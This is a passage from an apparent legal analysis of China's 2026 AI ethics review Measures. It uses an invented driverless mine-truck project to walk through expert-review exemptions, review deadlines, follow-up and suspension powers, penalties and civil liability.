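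The number of services that might benefit is large and growing. By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed national filing, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Local internet regulators had registered another 435 applications or functions that use a model already on file. Of these, 446 filings and 330 registrations came in 2025. The two totals add up to 1,183, but they count services, while the exemption applies to research and development projects. One company may run several projects for one service, and some of the services may not be on the review list. The totals also leave out recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis tools that don't count as generative AI services.

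The exemption could remove most public chatbots from expert review. MLex explains that generative AI services must file or register if they can influence or mobilise public opinion, so a chatbot influential enough to need expert review will usually also have to file. If filing satisfies the ethical condition, panels will mostly review projects under the other two entries, on human–machine fusion and highly autonomous decision systems.

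Filing alone doesn't exempt a project. The filing process must also treat ethical requirements as a condition or as part of supervision, and Article 26 doesn't state whether existing procedures do so. Geopolitechs reports that companies must now submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, which would help to meet this requirement, but the 2026 AI Measures themselves don't require such proof. A developer that wants to use the exemption should be able to point to the filing rule that covers ethics, especially as the Measures don't name anyone to confirm that a project is exempt.

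Timing is also a problem, because ethics review takes place before development begins and the chatbot's developer would have to rely on a filing it has not yet made. Companies file services that they intend to offer to the public. If the developer later decides to keep the chatbot for research, it may never file, and it would then have no grounds for skipping the panel. The committee could address this by recording that the exemption depends on a later filing.

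The exemption covers only expert review. The chatbot still needs its committee's approval, and because it remains a listed project, the organisation has to register it and normally review it every six months.

The mine trucks don't qualify by this route. Their software steers and brakes vehicles rather than producing synthetic media, recommending content or offering a generative AI service to the public, so the company has nothing to file in the three named fields. However, the article's list of fields ends with "and the like" (等), and the broader exemption in the 2023 Measures remains available where the 2026 text doesn't address the matter. A mine safety permit might therefore count in principle, but only if compliance with science ethics were a condition of the permit. An inspection that only checks the brakes wouldn't meet that test, even if it were stricter than an expert panel's review.

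The electricity company that connects a software agent to a power plant should take the project to a panel, even though it might have a better argument for skipping this step because the language model inside the agent may already be on file. The developer filed a service for the public, and that filing didn't cover the different risks of a project in which the model can open a valve.

### Keeping the same service centre from checking its own work

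Under Article 11, a service centre may not provide both the first review and the expert review "at the same time" (同时) for one AI project. If a small company used a centre for its first review, the province has to convene the expert panel itself or find another centre. The August 2025 draft already let authorities delegate expert review to a centre, so without the ban in the final text, a centre could have checked its own first opinion.

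The sensible reading of "at the same time" is that a centre may do either the first review or the expert review, but not both, even if they are months apart. Expert review always follows the first review, so a rule that only stopped a centre from doing both at once would almost never apply.

The rule doesn't prevent some conflicts of interest. A centre may also offer training and advice, and Article 11 doesn't stop it from helping the mining company write its application and then judging that application in an expert review. Two centres may depend on the same university for their staff. A province can avoid both problems by asking a centre about its earlier work for the applicant before appointing it. The province should also require the centre to follow the rules on panel size and voting, which Article 23 applies to expert review before its provision on delegation.

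Perhaps few provinces have a choice of centres for now. Xinhua reported in May 2026 that the ministry's pilot programme includes exploring how to set up such centres. The programme also includes organising expert reviews of high-risk AI projects, according to GMT8 Press' news summary *The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has launched the Artificial Intelligence*.

### A calendar for the mine trucks

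The dates below are invented. They assume that the mining company has its own committee, applies to its province and loses one week at each step that has no time limit.

| Step | Date | Time limit | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project leader applies to the committee | 1 March 2027 | None | How long the committee may take to accept the papers |
| Committee accepts the application | 8 March | Starts the 30 days for review | Nothing |
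| Committee gives its preliminary approval | 7 April | 30 days from acceptance | How long an extension may last |
| Province receives the application for expert review | 14 April | None | How soon the company must apply |
| Province returns the panel's opinion | 14 May | 30 days from receipt | What happens if the province is late |
| Committee gives its final approval | 21 May | None | How long the committee may take |
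| Company registers the project | 20 June | 30 days from approval | Nothing |

On this calendar, the company waits 81 days from application to final approval. The two reviews take 60 days, and the other 21 fall in the gaps between them. The company can shorten the gaps by preparing its papers for the panel while the committee is still deliberating. It can't safely promise its investors an approval date, because the committee may extend its review.

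As written, the province's deadline is stricter for AI than for other fields. The 2023 Measures "generally" (一般) allow 30 days for expert review, while the 2026 text drops that word and doesn't mention extensions. But neither text gives the company a remedy if the province misses the deadline, and a missed deadline doesn't count as approval. The 30 days include holidays, so experts have about a week less to work on an application that arrives just before the Spring Festival.

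If the panel disapproves in May, the company may need to rebuild the braking system, test it and return to the committee. The two reviews could then take another 60 days, on top of the engineering work. If the panel instead approves only the closed-road trials, and the committee treats the move to trials near workers as a major change in risk, the company needs new committee and expert reviews. These would delay the project by at least several weeks, but the second panel would have measurements from the actual ramp.

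In a public emergency, the 2023 Measures shorten the time limit for the whole review, including the expert panel's part, to 72 hours. The committee generally has 36 of those hours, which leaves the experts about 36. This would apply if, for example, an earthquake blocked a road and the company wanted to adapt its trucks to clear rubble where no driver could safely go.

Registration is the last step, and work can start before it. The trucks could begin their trials on 22 May and run for four weeks before the project appears on the national platform. The company has to enter its project plan and the results of both reviews, and update them when they change. 中国科学技术信息研究所's user manual for the platform (2023) has separate procedures for registering an ethics committee and a listed project, so the company still has to register the project even though it has registered its committee.

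Provinces can set the missing deadlines in their own rules, such as one for the committee's final decision. The pilot programme includes work on these rules. In August 2026 the industry ministry said it was organising ethics review in several cities, according to 新京报's *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查* (2026). Until its province sets those deadlines, the mining company should ask the committee and the provincial department for dates in writing before it books a contractor to remove the drivers' cabs.

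## Following up an approved project and suspending it

The truck trials can begin after final approval, on 21 May 2027 in the invented calendar. While the project runs, the project leader must report changes in risk, the ethics committee must re-examine the project, and the company must keep the national platform up to date.

### Reporting changes and follow-up review

Article 17 of the 2026 AI Measures requires the project leader to identify changes in ethical risk promptly (及时) and report them to the committee or service centre. The 2023 Measures set a low threshold for reporting, since Article 20 requires the leader to report when a change to the plan or the surroundings "may have caused" the risks to change (CSET's translation). For example, if the mine opens a footpath beside the haul road, the leader should report it because more people now walk near the trucks, even though the software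 is the same. Neither text defines "promptly" in hours or days.

The committee must also conduct its own follow-up reviews, generally at least every 12 months, or every six for a listed project. The Measures don't specify when the period starts, but if it starts at final approval, the trucks' first follow-up review is due by 21 November 2027. A committee may review sooner. The decision form in Chongqing's review guide has a blank for the number of months between reviews, and a committee could reasonably write "three" while the trucks are new.

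Under Article 19 of the 2023 Measures, the committee examines whether the company has followed or changed its plan, whether it has carried out its risk controls, and whether the risks may be changing. It can require documents from the project leader. For the trucks, the most useful documents would be a record of every stop command since the last review and a list of the software versions in use.

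A follow-up review can use the simplified procedure if the project has had no major adjustment. The committee relies partly on the project leader to report adjustments, so a project with an unreported major adjustment may also get the simplified review.

A major change in the risks of a listed project requires a new committee review and a new expert review. For other projects, the committee decides whether a new review is necessary. Neither text defines "major" or automatically suspends the project during these reviews. The trucks could therefore keep running for the 60 days the two reviews may take, unless the committee halts them.

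### Registration and annual reports

The company has 30 days from approval to register a listed project, and 30 days from setting up its committee to register the committee. According to the platform's user manual, a member of the project staff fills in the project's details, the committee adds the results of the ethics and expert reviews, and the organisation's administrator checks the entry and submits it to MOST. Supervising departments can then read it.

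The manual names four tabs for each project: basic information, the plan, related documents, and the two reviews. None is specifically for follow-up reviews or suspensions, but a suspension changes both the plan and the status of the review, so the company should record it as an update in the plan and review tabs.

By 31 March each year, the organisation also submits a report on its committee's work in the previous year and another on the progress of its listed projects. Service centres must report on their work too. Chongqing asks for an additional form that counts follow-up reviews, reviews of changes and emergency reviews. These counts can show that a committee never follows anything up, but not whether its reviews found problems.

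Annual reports come too late to warn of danger. If a truck failed to respond to a stop command on 5 January 2028, the report covering that year wouldn't be due until 31 March 2029, almost 15 months later. Neither set of Measures requires the company to alert its province immediately after a dangerous incident.

The industry ministry's pilot programme may help fill this gap. According to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*, the programme was due to run from 1 June to 30 November 2026 and included a database of risk cases and a three-tier network for sharing information, reporting risks and giving early warnings. Xinhua reported that the ministry also wanted a national service to monitor ethical risks. An early warning could give other mines time to check their trucks, but only if the company that discovered the fault reported it.

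### The committee's power to suspend or end a project

Both sets of Measures let the committee suspend (暂停) or end (终止) a project "when necessary" (必要时), but they don't list the grounds for doing so. A good reason would be that the project no longer has something its approval depended on, such as a working stop button.

Article 20 of the 2023 Measures makes this power less clear. After a report of changed risk, the committee gives an opinion on whether to continue or suspend the work, which sounds like advice the company could decline. But Article 19 lets the committee decide on a suspension in a follow-up review, and no rule prevents it from starting that review the day a report arrives. Article 17 of the 2026 text covers the leader's reports and the committee's power together, which also supports treating a suspension as binding.

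A suspension probably needs the usual two-thirds vote of the members present. The Chongqing decision form supports this reading, because it records votes for suspending or ending a study alongside votes for approving one. If so, a three-to-two vote at a meeting of five would be too narrow either to approve a study or to suspend it later.

Assembling five members may also take days. The Measures don't give the chair an interim power to halt a project, but the company could promise in its project plan to pause the trials at the chair's request until the committee can meet. The committee could make that promise a condition of approval.

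The texts don't limit how long a suspension may last or specify who can lift it. Presumably the committee that imposed it can do so, by the same majority. The project leader can probably appeal, since the appeal provisions cover the committee's decisions, but it is unclear whether work may resume while the appeal is pending. Work shouldn't resume during that time, because the trucks would then be back on the road before anyone had repaired them.

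### Three different ways of stopping

A committee's suspension of a project, an operator's use of the stop button and a company's decision to take a product out of service affect different things and have different legal or ethical bases, though they are easy to confuse.

| Act | Who decides | What stops | Basis in the ethics texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a running system | An operator or another user | A truck or the fleet | The human control clause; Article 15(3) of the 2026 text makes the committee consider whether users can intervene |
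| Withdrawing a product | The mine for its own trucks; the manufacturer for what it supplies | Use of the trucks or of one software version | No express power in either set of Measures; Article 17 of the 2021 Norms calls on suppliers to prepare for emergencies |
| Halting research and development | The ethics committee or service centre | Trials and other development work | Article 19 of the 2023 Measures; Article 17 of the 2026 text |

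Stopping a truck, taking the fleet out of service and suspending the trials can each happen without the others. An operator can stop a truck for ten minutes without affecting the project's approval. The mine can take the whole fleet out of service while its engineers continue to develop the software. If a committee suspends the trials, somebody at the mine still has to stop the trucks.

Halting all development could prolong the danger, because engineers need to write and test a repair. The 2026 text lets the committee suspend "relevant" (相关) activities, which allows a narrower suspension. The committee could, for example, ban driving on the haul road but allow work on computers and on a truck with its wheels blocked.

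The ethics texts are weakest on withdrawing a product. Road vehicles have more specific rules. A government guide to the approval, recall and software updating of connected cars, *智能网联汽车产品准入、召回及软件在线升级管理与技术指南*, requires manufacturers to monitor safety events, set up procedures for reporting them, and investigate accidents. But it covers cars with Level 2 driver assistance, so it wouldn't apply to a driverless mine truck.

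### When a system leaves development

Follow-up review applies to an approved scientific or technological activity (科技活动). If the mine finishes its trials, stops changing the software and only hauls ore, the committee's power to suspend the project probably ends, because there is no development left to suspend. No article describes how a project closes. The 2021 Norms still apply, since Article 2 covers the supply and use of AI, but they don't require any committee to check whether operators can still stop the trucks.

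Local rules may extend the committee's role. Chongqing's guide also covers the supply and use of AI, so a committee there has good reason to continue its reviews after development ends.

Elsewhere, whether the six-monthly reviews continue depends on what counts as development. A company that regularly changes its driving software is still developing it, even if the trucks already earn money. But the company has a motive to declare the project finished so that the reviews stop. A committee can guard against this by defining the end of the project in its approval, for example as 12 months without a change to the driving or braking software, and by requiring a new application for any later change.

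### Emergency review

Emergency review speeds up approval for urgent work. CSET translates the events that trigger it as "sudden public security incidents", but the Chinese term, 突发公共事件, also includes natural disasters, serious accidents and epidemics. A committee must write its emergency procedure in advance, and the 2023 Measures also require training.

The general limit of 72 hours includes any expert review, and the final 2026 text generally allows 36 hours for the review that comes before it. The August 2025 draft by the Chinese Ministry of Industry and Information Technology instead allowed 36 hours for "preparatory work", which could have meant only assembling the papers.

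The right specialist may not be available at such short notice. The 2023 Measures require a committee member from the relevant field to take part, or an outside adviser if the committee has none. The 2026 text says only that the committee may invite advisers when necessary. The older requirement should still apply, because the newer text doesn't specify which members must attend an emergency review.

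Article 39 of the 2023 Measures forbids organisations and individuals from using an emergency as an excuse to avoid review or lower review standards. The 2026 text doesn't repeat this ban, so the older rule still applies to AI. The 2026 text does require emergency reviews to maintain both quality and speed.

The ban is hard to apply because the committee also weighs risks against benefits. When people are trapped under rubble, the benefit of sending in a truck is much greater, so the committee can accept a higher risk without lowering its standard. It must still consider whether operators can stop the truck. Both texts call for closer follow-up of work approved this way, but neither sets a shorter interval for it.

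### A software update that lets the trucks restart

The details of this incident are invented. The approval of 21 May covers trials near workers, on condition that only the control room can restart a stopped truck. On 14 September 2027, the company updates the software to reduce unnecessary stops caused by gaps in the radio signal. The stop button still applies the brakes directly, but the new software releases them whenever a lost signal returns.

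That afternoon, an operator stops a loaded truck on the wet ramp because the surveyor is kneeling 20 metres below it, where its sensors do not detect her. The signal drops out and returns, and the truck moves off, gaining half a metre per second every second. The operator takes 4 seconds to notice and another 2.3 seconds to reapply the brakes, by which time the truck has travelled about 10 metres. It travels another 5 metres before stopping 5 metres from the surveyor.

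The project leader must report this to the committee promptly. She probably should also have reported the update before installing it. Because the software controls when the brakes are released, the company would have a weak argument for calling the update routine maintenance rather than a change to the plan. The Measures do not require the operator or the surveyor to report the incident, but they are entitled to complain to the company or the provincial department, which gives them another way to raise it if the project leader does not report it.

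The ethics rules don't require the company to inform the province at once, although mine safety rules may require a separate report. The company must update the platform if the project's plan or review status changes, and describe the project's progress in the annual report due by 31 March 2028, more than six months later.

The operator can stop the truck, and the mine manager can stop the fleet and restore the old software. Both should act before the committee meets. The committee can then suspend the trials. The province can supervise and investigate, but neither set of Measures expressly allows it to suspend the project. However, the expert panel it convened could have prevented the trials from starting.

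The committee next has to decide whether there has been a major change in the risk. If the company wants to keep the new software, the answer is surely yes, because a stop command that the truck can cancel no longer protects anyone. The company would then need a new committee review and a new expert review.

The company may instead argue that restoring the old software returns the risk to the level that the committee and the panel accepted in May. This is a fair argument if the old version keeps the brakes on. But the earlier tests may never have included a signal that disappears and returns after a stop, so the old version could have the same fault. The committee should see that test repeated at several places on the ramp before it lets the trials resume.

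The rules are less helpful if the manufacturer wrote the update and leads the project. The manufacturer's project leader then reports to the manufacturer's own committee, and the Measures don't specifically require the mine's staff to tell the manufacturer what they saw. It is also unclear whether either committee could suspend the other organisation's work if the mine's committee recognised the manufacturer's review instead of conducting its own. The partners can settle both points in their contract.

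A second mine may already be using the same software in finished trucks. There is no development project there for a committee to suspend, and neither set of Measures requires the manufacturer to warn the mine or withdraw the update. The mine's operators can press the stop button, but they won't know that the truck may start again unless somebody tells them about the fault.

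## What a breach costs and how far the rules bind

A mining company that skips expert review breaks both sets of Measures. Neither sets a fine, and both refer officials to other laws for sanctions. Under those laws, a company can face heavy penalties if it took public money or if one of its trucks injures somebody. A privately funded company that skipped the review and hurt nobody will probably face only an order to correct the violation, and perhaps a warning.

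### Why the ethics texts contain no fines

Article 16 of China's Administrative Penalty Law allows only laws, regulations and formal rules (规章) to create administrative penalties, and expressly bars other normative documents from doing so. Under Article 38, a penalty without a legal basis is void. Both sets of Measures are normative documents, so their drafters couldn't have added a fine. The absence of fines is therefore poor evidence that the ministries took the duty lightly. But it does mean that officials can't lawfully fine anyone based on the Measures alone. If a provincial department fined the mining company 100,000 yuan on that basis, the company should win in court.

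If the Measures were reissued as a departmental rule, they could create only warnings, public reprimands and limited fines. State Council guidance from 2021 generally caps these fines at 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 where a breach has harmed people's life or health. Either amount is small for a company that can afford forty driverless trucks. A serious fine for building an uncontrollable system would have to come from a law or a regulation.

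The 2021 Norms are weaker still, because the body that issued them can only offer guidance and no legislature or ministry has turned them into law. Some articles are worded as prohibitions. Article 20, in the AGORA version, forbids using AI to endanger public safety or production safety, but an official who wanted to punish that conduct would have to use another law.

### What counts as a breach

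Article 47 of the 2023 Measures, in CSET's translation, lists five breaches by organisations and their staff, followed by a catch-all for any other violation:

- obtaining approval by fraud, or forging review documents;
- carrying out a listed project without passing both the committee's review and expert review;
- carrying out any other project without the approval it needs;
- going beyond the approved scope;
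- interfering with a review.

The mine would go beyond the scope if it ran trucks near workers when the committee had approved only a closed road. A manager who threatened an engineer on the committee would be committing interference. A project leader who fails to report a change in risk falls under the catch-all.

The listed breaches don't include building a truck that nobody can stop. If the company described the truck honestly and both the committee and the panel approved it, the company has followed the procedure and committed no listed breach. Committee members may have committed one, because Article 48 covers members who neglect their duty, falsify materials or act out of favouritism. For example, a member who approved the truck without asking about its brakes would have trouble defending that vote.

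An organisation has the first responsibility for investigating breaches by its own staff. When the organisation or its head is suspected, the department above it investigates. A private mining company usually has no department above it, so under Article 49 the province's science department investigates. A different department may be in charge of AI ethics review, particularly now that the industry ministry leads on AI. The 2026 text doesn't specify which of the two should investigate, so each could reasonably wait for the other.

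### The four laws behind Article 32

Article 32 of the 2026 AI Measures, in the Institute of Physics reprint, names four laws under which officials should investigate and punish violations. Three of them deal mainly with data and networks.

| Law | Conduct it punishes | Heaviest sanctions | Use against a skipped expert review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and Technology Progress Law | Research that breaches science ethics or the rules for managing research | Loss of public funds, confiscation of gains, bans on public projects and permits | Direct, but with no set fine |
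| Personal Information Protection Law | Unlawful handling of personal information | 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover | Only if the project also mishandles personal information |
| Data Security Law | Failure to protect data | 10 million yuan, for breaches involving the state's core data | Only if the project also fails to protect data |
| Cybersecurity Law | Failure to secure networks | 10 million yuan, for the gravest failures | Only if the project also leaves a network insecure |

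The large fines therefore apply to other conduct. The Cybersecurity Law may apply if the mining company leaves its control network open and an intruder takes over the trucks, but probably not if the network is secure and the trucks have no stop button. The wording of the Data Security Law comes closer, because Article 28 requires research on new data technology to respect social morality and ethics. However, the law's main penalty article omits Article 28 and covers other duties, such as risk monitoring.

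Only the Science and Technology Progress Law deals with ethics review itself. Article 103, in China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Scientific and Technological Progress* (2021), requires research institutions, universities and companies to set up a review mechanism "in accordance with relevant regulations of the state" and to review their activities. The duty to review is therefore a legal one, and the Measures supply the detail, such as which projects need a panel. Article 107 adds that scientific activities must comply with the rules for managing them.

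Two articles then provide sanctions, and the penalties depend on which one an official applies. Article 113 covers activities that breach the management rules. The department orders the organisation to correct the breach within a time limit, and may issue a warning or public reprimand, recover public money and end a publicly funded project. In serious cases it bans the organisation from publicly funded research for a period. Article 112 covers research that endangers public interests or human health, or compromises science ethics. It adds confiscation of illegal gains and, in serious cases, a ban on applying for permits for related scientific activities.

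Skipping expert review fits Article 113 better, because the company broke a procedural rule. An official could argue that Article 112 applies because testing heavy trucks near people without the required review is itself unethical. The company would reply that its trucks were safe and only the panel's opinion was missing. That reply is persuasive if the trials went well and the trucks could stop, but much less so if the company skipped the panel because it knew the trucks couldn't stop.

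Neither article sets an amount for a fine on ethics breaches. Article 112 refers to administrative penalties "according to law", so the penalties themselves must be found in another statute. The law does expressly allow fines for fabricating results or trading in academic papers (Article 112, second paragraph) and for serious misuse of research money (Article 110). A company that invents a braking result therefore faces a clearer risk of a fine than one that never submits its real results to the panel.

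### Rights that already have legal force

The human control clause's right to refuse an AI service has a partial counterpart in law. Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects their rights, and refuse a decision made solely by automated means. The loan applicant who never interacted with the bank's credit model can rely on Article 24 without proving that she was a "user". A bank that ignores her request risks the heavy sanctions in the table.

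The right doesn't include suspending the model. It also depends on personal information, so it doesn't help a surveyor endangered by a truck's mass and speed.

The Cybersecurity Law's new Article 20 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its first paragraph, as translated in Cowhig (2026), *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*, commits the state to supporting AI research and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and security supervision. This puts AI ethics in a national law and gives ministries a stronger legal basis for writing further norms. But the paragraph assigns every task to the state, so a developer can't breach it, and it doesn't mention human control.

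Article 32 also refers to "other" laws and regulations, and some of these address the danger in the mine more directly. Under the Work Safety Law, inspectors who find a major hazard can order a company to withdraw its workers and stop using the equipment. Workers may stop work or leave when they face immediate danger. A company responsible for an ordinary accident, a category that includes one or two deaths, faces a fine of 300,000 to 1 million yuan. Article 134-1 of the Criminal Law allows up to a year in prison for disabling alarms or protective equipment in breach of safety rules, if this creates a real danger of a major accident. The mechanic who tapes over a truck's sensor could face far more serious consequences under that article than under the AI Measures.

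Safety law doesn't replace ethics review, however. An inspector may find that the trucks meet every equipment standard even though those standards don't cover software that releases the brakes when a radio signal returns.

### How public funders can punish a breach

Officials have more ways to punish a breach when the research is publicly funded. The main instrument is the science ministry's (科学技术部) rule on violations in scientific activities, *科学技术活动违规行为调查处理规定* (2026). It took effect on 20 March 2026, the date of the AI Measures, and ranks above them because the minister issued it by order. Departments may warn an organisation, summon its managers, suspend or end a project, recover the money, and ban the organisation from publicly funded research.

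A ban lasts up to two years if the violation didn't affect the project's main tasks. If it did and caused serious harm, the ban lasts two to five years, and in the worst cases it can be permanent. Managers directly responsible for an organised violation face a ban of the same length.

Article 47 of the ministry's rule requires officials to punish breaches of science ethics separately, under the Science and Technology Progress Law and similar laws, but lets them use the rule's investigation procedure. The rule's own list of violations by organisations also does not include skipping ethics review. A company that falsely told its funder it had passed every review would be easier to punish, because the list includes fraud in project applications and inspections.

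A separate rule on research misconduct, 科技部等二十二部门's *科研失信行为调查处理规则* (2022), issued jointly by 22 government and Party bodies, also counts it as misconduct to obtain ethics approval by deception or to forge approval documents. Funders can punish misconduct without going to court. In one case, which concerned purchased research data rather than ethics review, the national science foundation cancelled a researcher's grant, recovered the money and barred him from applying for three years, as reported in 环球网's *涉买卖论文等 20多名学者因科研不端被通报批评*.

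Funders can also write the requirements into their agreements. Under Article 49 of the science ministry's rule, departments are to include its requirements in project documents and letters of commitment. A funder could go further and make each grant payment depend on the panel's approval and a successful test of the stop button. It would then only need to show that the company had broken the agreement.

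### How cities, contracts and filing rules add force

Chongqing's review guide, which draws on the 2021 Norms, describes breaches more broadly than the national 2023 Measures. The catch-all clause in the Measures covers other violations of "these Measures", while Chongqing's covers other violations of science ethics provisions (科技伦理规定). A Chongqing official could argue that these provisions include the human control clause. A company whose trucks run on AI that nobody can suspend would then be in breach even if it had followed the review procedure.

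The argument is weak because the Norms may not be binding enough to count as "provisions", and because Article 27 describes the guide as general guidance that laws, regulations and rules override. Even if the argument succeeds, Chongqing has widened the duty without adding a sanction, because Article 25 refers the official to the same national laws for a penalty.

A city with the power to pass local regulations can do more, because the Administrative Penalty Law lets these regulations create most kinds of penalty, including fines, though not detention or the loss of a business licence. Shenzhen's regulation on promoting the AI industry, in force since November 2022, provides for a municipal AI ethics committee. It mainly promotes the industry, but an amendment could require dangerous systems to have a working stop function and set a fine for leaving it out. Such a fine would have a much stronger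 legal basis than one based on the Measures.

Filing rules can also make an ethics requirement hard to avoid. A chatbot developer that has to file proof of ethics review can't launch without it, whatever the AI Measures provide about penalties.

No filing is required for the trucks, so a contract may be the best substitute. The mine could require the manufacturer to obtain expert approval, demonstrate a stop on the wet ramp and report faults found at other mines. The manufacturer would owe damages if it failed. An insurer could also refuse to cover driverless operation until it had seen the panel's opinion. These arrangements turn vague norms into specific duties with financial consequences, but they bind only those who sign, and the surveyor has no say in whether the mine insists on them.

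### What the Supreme People's Court added

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued opinions on disputes involving AI. They make autonomy and control relevant to who pays for an injury. 人民法院报's *技术不是"免责牌"* (2026) quotes a member of the court's judicial committee calling the opinions a normative document, so they guide judges in applying existing law. They don't turn the 2021 Norms or the Measures into law.

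孙昊亮's *规则转译* (2026), a law professor's commentary, explains that liability depends on fault unless a law provides otherwise. In judging fault, courts consider the setting, the system's degree of autonomy, its transparency, its potential risks and whether prevention was technically possible. For AI in physical products such as self-driving cars, courts apply product liability. To decide whether the product was defective, they consider its purpose, its ability to learn and how far users could control it.

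In China Daily's *Legal guidelines 'seat belt' for artificial intelligence use* (2026), the legal scholar Shen Weixing describes a simpler rule of no liability without fault. This is fair for most chatbots but misleading for trucks. Under the Civil Code, the producer of a defective product is liable for the injuries it causes, whether or not the victim can prove fault. So the manufacturer could have to pay for injuries caused by a truck that nobody could stop in time, even if its engineers had been careful.

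This rule may not cover trial trucks, because a producer has a defence if it had not yet put the product into circulation. If the mining company develops the software itself and tests it on its own roads, an injured contractor would probably have to prove the company's fault. A skipped expert review would support her claim but wouldn't prove fault by itself, and the company could argue that the panel would have approved the trucks anyway. But the company would have to explain why it tested a machine on the review list without the outside check that the rules require.

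Having control can also expose users to liability. A truck without a reliable stop button is more likely to be defective, but a manufacturer that supplied one can blame an operator who pressed it too late. 刘言's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026) reports a senior judge as saying that liability should match a party's duty of care and its ability to control the system. The judge was discussing copyright, but the same reasoning in an injury case would require a court to consider how much control the operator actually had. An operator who watches ten trucks and has two seconds to react shouldn't be blamed merely because she had a stop button.

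The opinions may also make logs more valuable. 孙 explains that if a party holds electronic data and refuses without good reason to produce them, a court may presume that the other side's claim is true. A company that hides the record of a failed stop command could therefore lose on that point. The presumption may not apply to a company that never kept a record, but the injured person could then argue that keeping no logs was itself careless, since an ethics committee has to check for them.

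### Exhortation or a step towards law

One can read the human control texts as exhortation, because the Norms have no penalty, the Measures rely on penalties in other rules, and those penalties barely apply to a company without public funding. The promised legislation is also late. The 2022 opinions on science ethics set out plans to work on laws for AI and two other fields by 2025, yet 最高人民法院's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026) states that China still has no dedicated AI law.

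Officials may instead be moving deliberately from principles to duties as they learn what works. The principles of 2019 led to the Norms of 2021, a review procedure in 2023 and more detailed criteria for AI in 2026. 孙 describes a similar method in the court's opinions, which set rules where agreement exists and leave disputed questions open until judges have more experience. The five-year plan for 2026–2030 calls for better laws, policies and ethical guidelines on AI. According to the news site ifeng, the national economic planning agency promised on 3 November 2026 to speed up AI legislation and to set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

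Ethics rules can be followed by binding law, as happened with gene editing in China. After a scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018, China made implanting gene-edited embryos a crime, effective 2021. But that change followed an international scandal, so it is weaker evidence that China plans to move from ethics rules to law.

The second reading fits the duty to seek review better, because that duty has moved from general advice to a procedure with a basis in national law. The right to suspend an AI system at any time is better described as exhortation. Later texts have repeated the phrase about human control without giving anyone that right, and the laws behind Article 32 don't contain it. The human control clause will also have moved from advice to law if a future AI law requires certain systems to have a working stop function and sets a penalty for leaving it out, but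 the promise of November 2026 doesn't commit to that.

### A mine operator that skipped expert review

This example is invented and follows the earlier calendar up to the committee's preliminary approval on 7 April 2027. The company starts its trials the next day instead of applying to the province. This saves it about six weeks, since final approval would have come on 21 May. In June a mechanic complains to the provincial science department.

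The breach is easy to prove because the trucks are on the review list and no panel has reviewed them. If the department uses the science ministry's investigation procedure, it has 15 working days to decide whether to accept the complaint and six months, extendable by another six, to finish the investigation. It can act on the danger before then. The same procedure requires investigators who find a possible threat to public health or safety to report it immediately or pass the case to the responsible department, which could be the mine safety inspectorate.

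Suppose the company used only its own money and nobody was hurt. Under Article 113 of the Science and Technology Progress Law, the department would order it to correct the breach, which should mean stopping the trials until the panel approves them. The department could also issue a warning or a public reprimand. The company would lose roughly the six weeks it had gained, plus the cost of leaving the trucks idle, so a manager who thought discovery unlikely might decide the breach was worth the risk.

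A serious breach would have heavier consequences. Article 107 requires officials to enter serious violators of the management rules in a database of research dishonesty, and the science ministry's rule provides for sharing the database's data with the national credit information platform. Lenders or customers might then treat the company with more caution. If the trucks had hauled ore for sale, officials could also try to confiscate the profit as illegal gains under Article 112. The company would answer that trucks with drivers would have hauled the same ore, so it had gained at most the wages it saved on drivers.

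If the company had a public grant of 2 million yuan, the funder could stop the payments, recover the money and end the project. If the company had also reported that every review was complete, it would be accused of fraud and could be banned from public research, as could the managers who approved the report.

If a truck had killed the surveyor, the skipped review would have been a smaller part of a larger case. The company could have faced a work safety fine and a compensation claim, and its managers could have faced prosecution if they had broken safety rules. The missing panel opinion would have been evidence of how they had treated a known risk.

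The company can improve its position by acting before the department does. The science ministry's rule allows lighter treatment for those who admit a violation, cooperate with investigators and prevent harm, and requires heavier treatment for those who destroy evidence or retaliate against the person who complained. The company should therefore stop the trucks, keep the logs, apply to the province and leave the mechanic in his job. If it disagrees with the department's decision, it can ask the department for a review within 15 days, apply for administrative reconsideration or go to court. Asking for a review doesn't suspend the decision, so the trucks would have to stay parked while the company waited.

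## What is known about compliance

In the last example, the province learned about the skipped review only because a mechanic complained. A journalist, investor or union official would have had trouble noticing it, because organisations and officials publish very little about individual reviews. In early December 2026, no national total was known for AI projects that ethics committees had reviewed, refused or suspended. The industry ministry's six-month pilot had ended only days before.

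The public record is thin and hard to interpret. An ethics review committee that privately makes a company fix a problem with human control may leave no more public evidence than a committee that never meets.

### What an outsider can check

Article 3 of the 2023 Measures calls for ethics review to be transparent, with public rules and procedures. It doesn't call for decisions to be made public, and it leaves trade secrets and state secrets to other rules. An outsider can therefore expect the mining company to show how its committee works, but not what the committee decided about the trucks. Article 4 requires the company to provide the committee with staff, an office and money. If the company can't produce the committee's rules or name anyone who works for it, the committee probably isn't operating.

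Dates are the easiest evidence to use because checking them takes no technical knowledge. If the company's website announced the start of trials on 8 April and the final approval is dated 21 May, the company broke the rules. A buyer, lender or insurer can demand the approval, the panel's opinion and the latest follow-up review before signing a contract. A journalist has less leverage but can ask the province whether it convened a panel. China's regulation on open government information lets people request records from a department, although the department may refuse in order to protect trade secrets.

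Complete paperwork doesn't prove that people can stop the trucks. To judge that, an outsider needs to know how many stop commands operators have given since the last review, how many failed and how long the slowest one took. Suppose the company reports that 409 of 412 commands worked. The three failures matter more than the 99.3 per cent success rate, particularly if they all happened on the wet ramp. A report of no failures also needs checking, because the company may not record them.

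### Figures on committees, panels and penalties

The table covers AI projects under both sets of Measures. A notice on a local government website could easily have gone unnoticed nationally, so "none known" doesn't mean no case exists.

| Evidence | Figures known in early December 2026 | Where to expect more |
|---|---|---|
| Registered ethics committees | None known | MOST, which runs the national platform |
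| Registered listed projects | None known | MOST, and organisations' annual reports |
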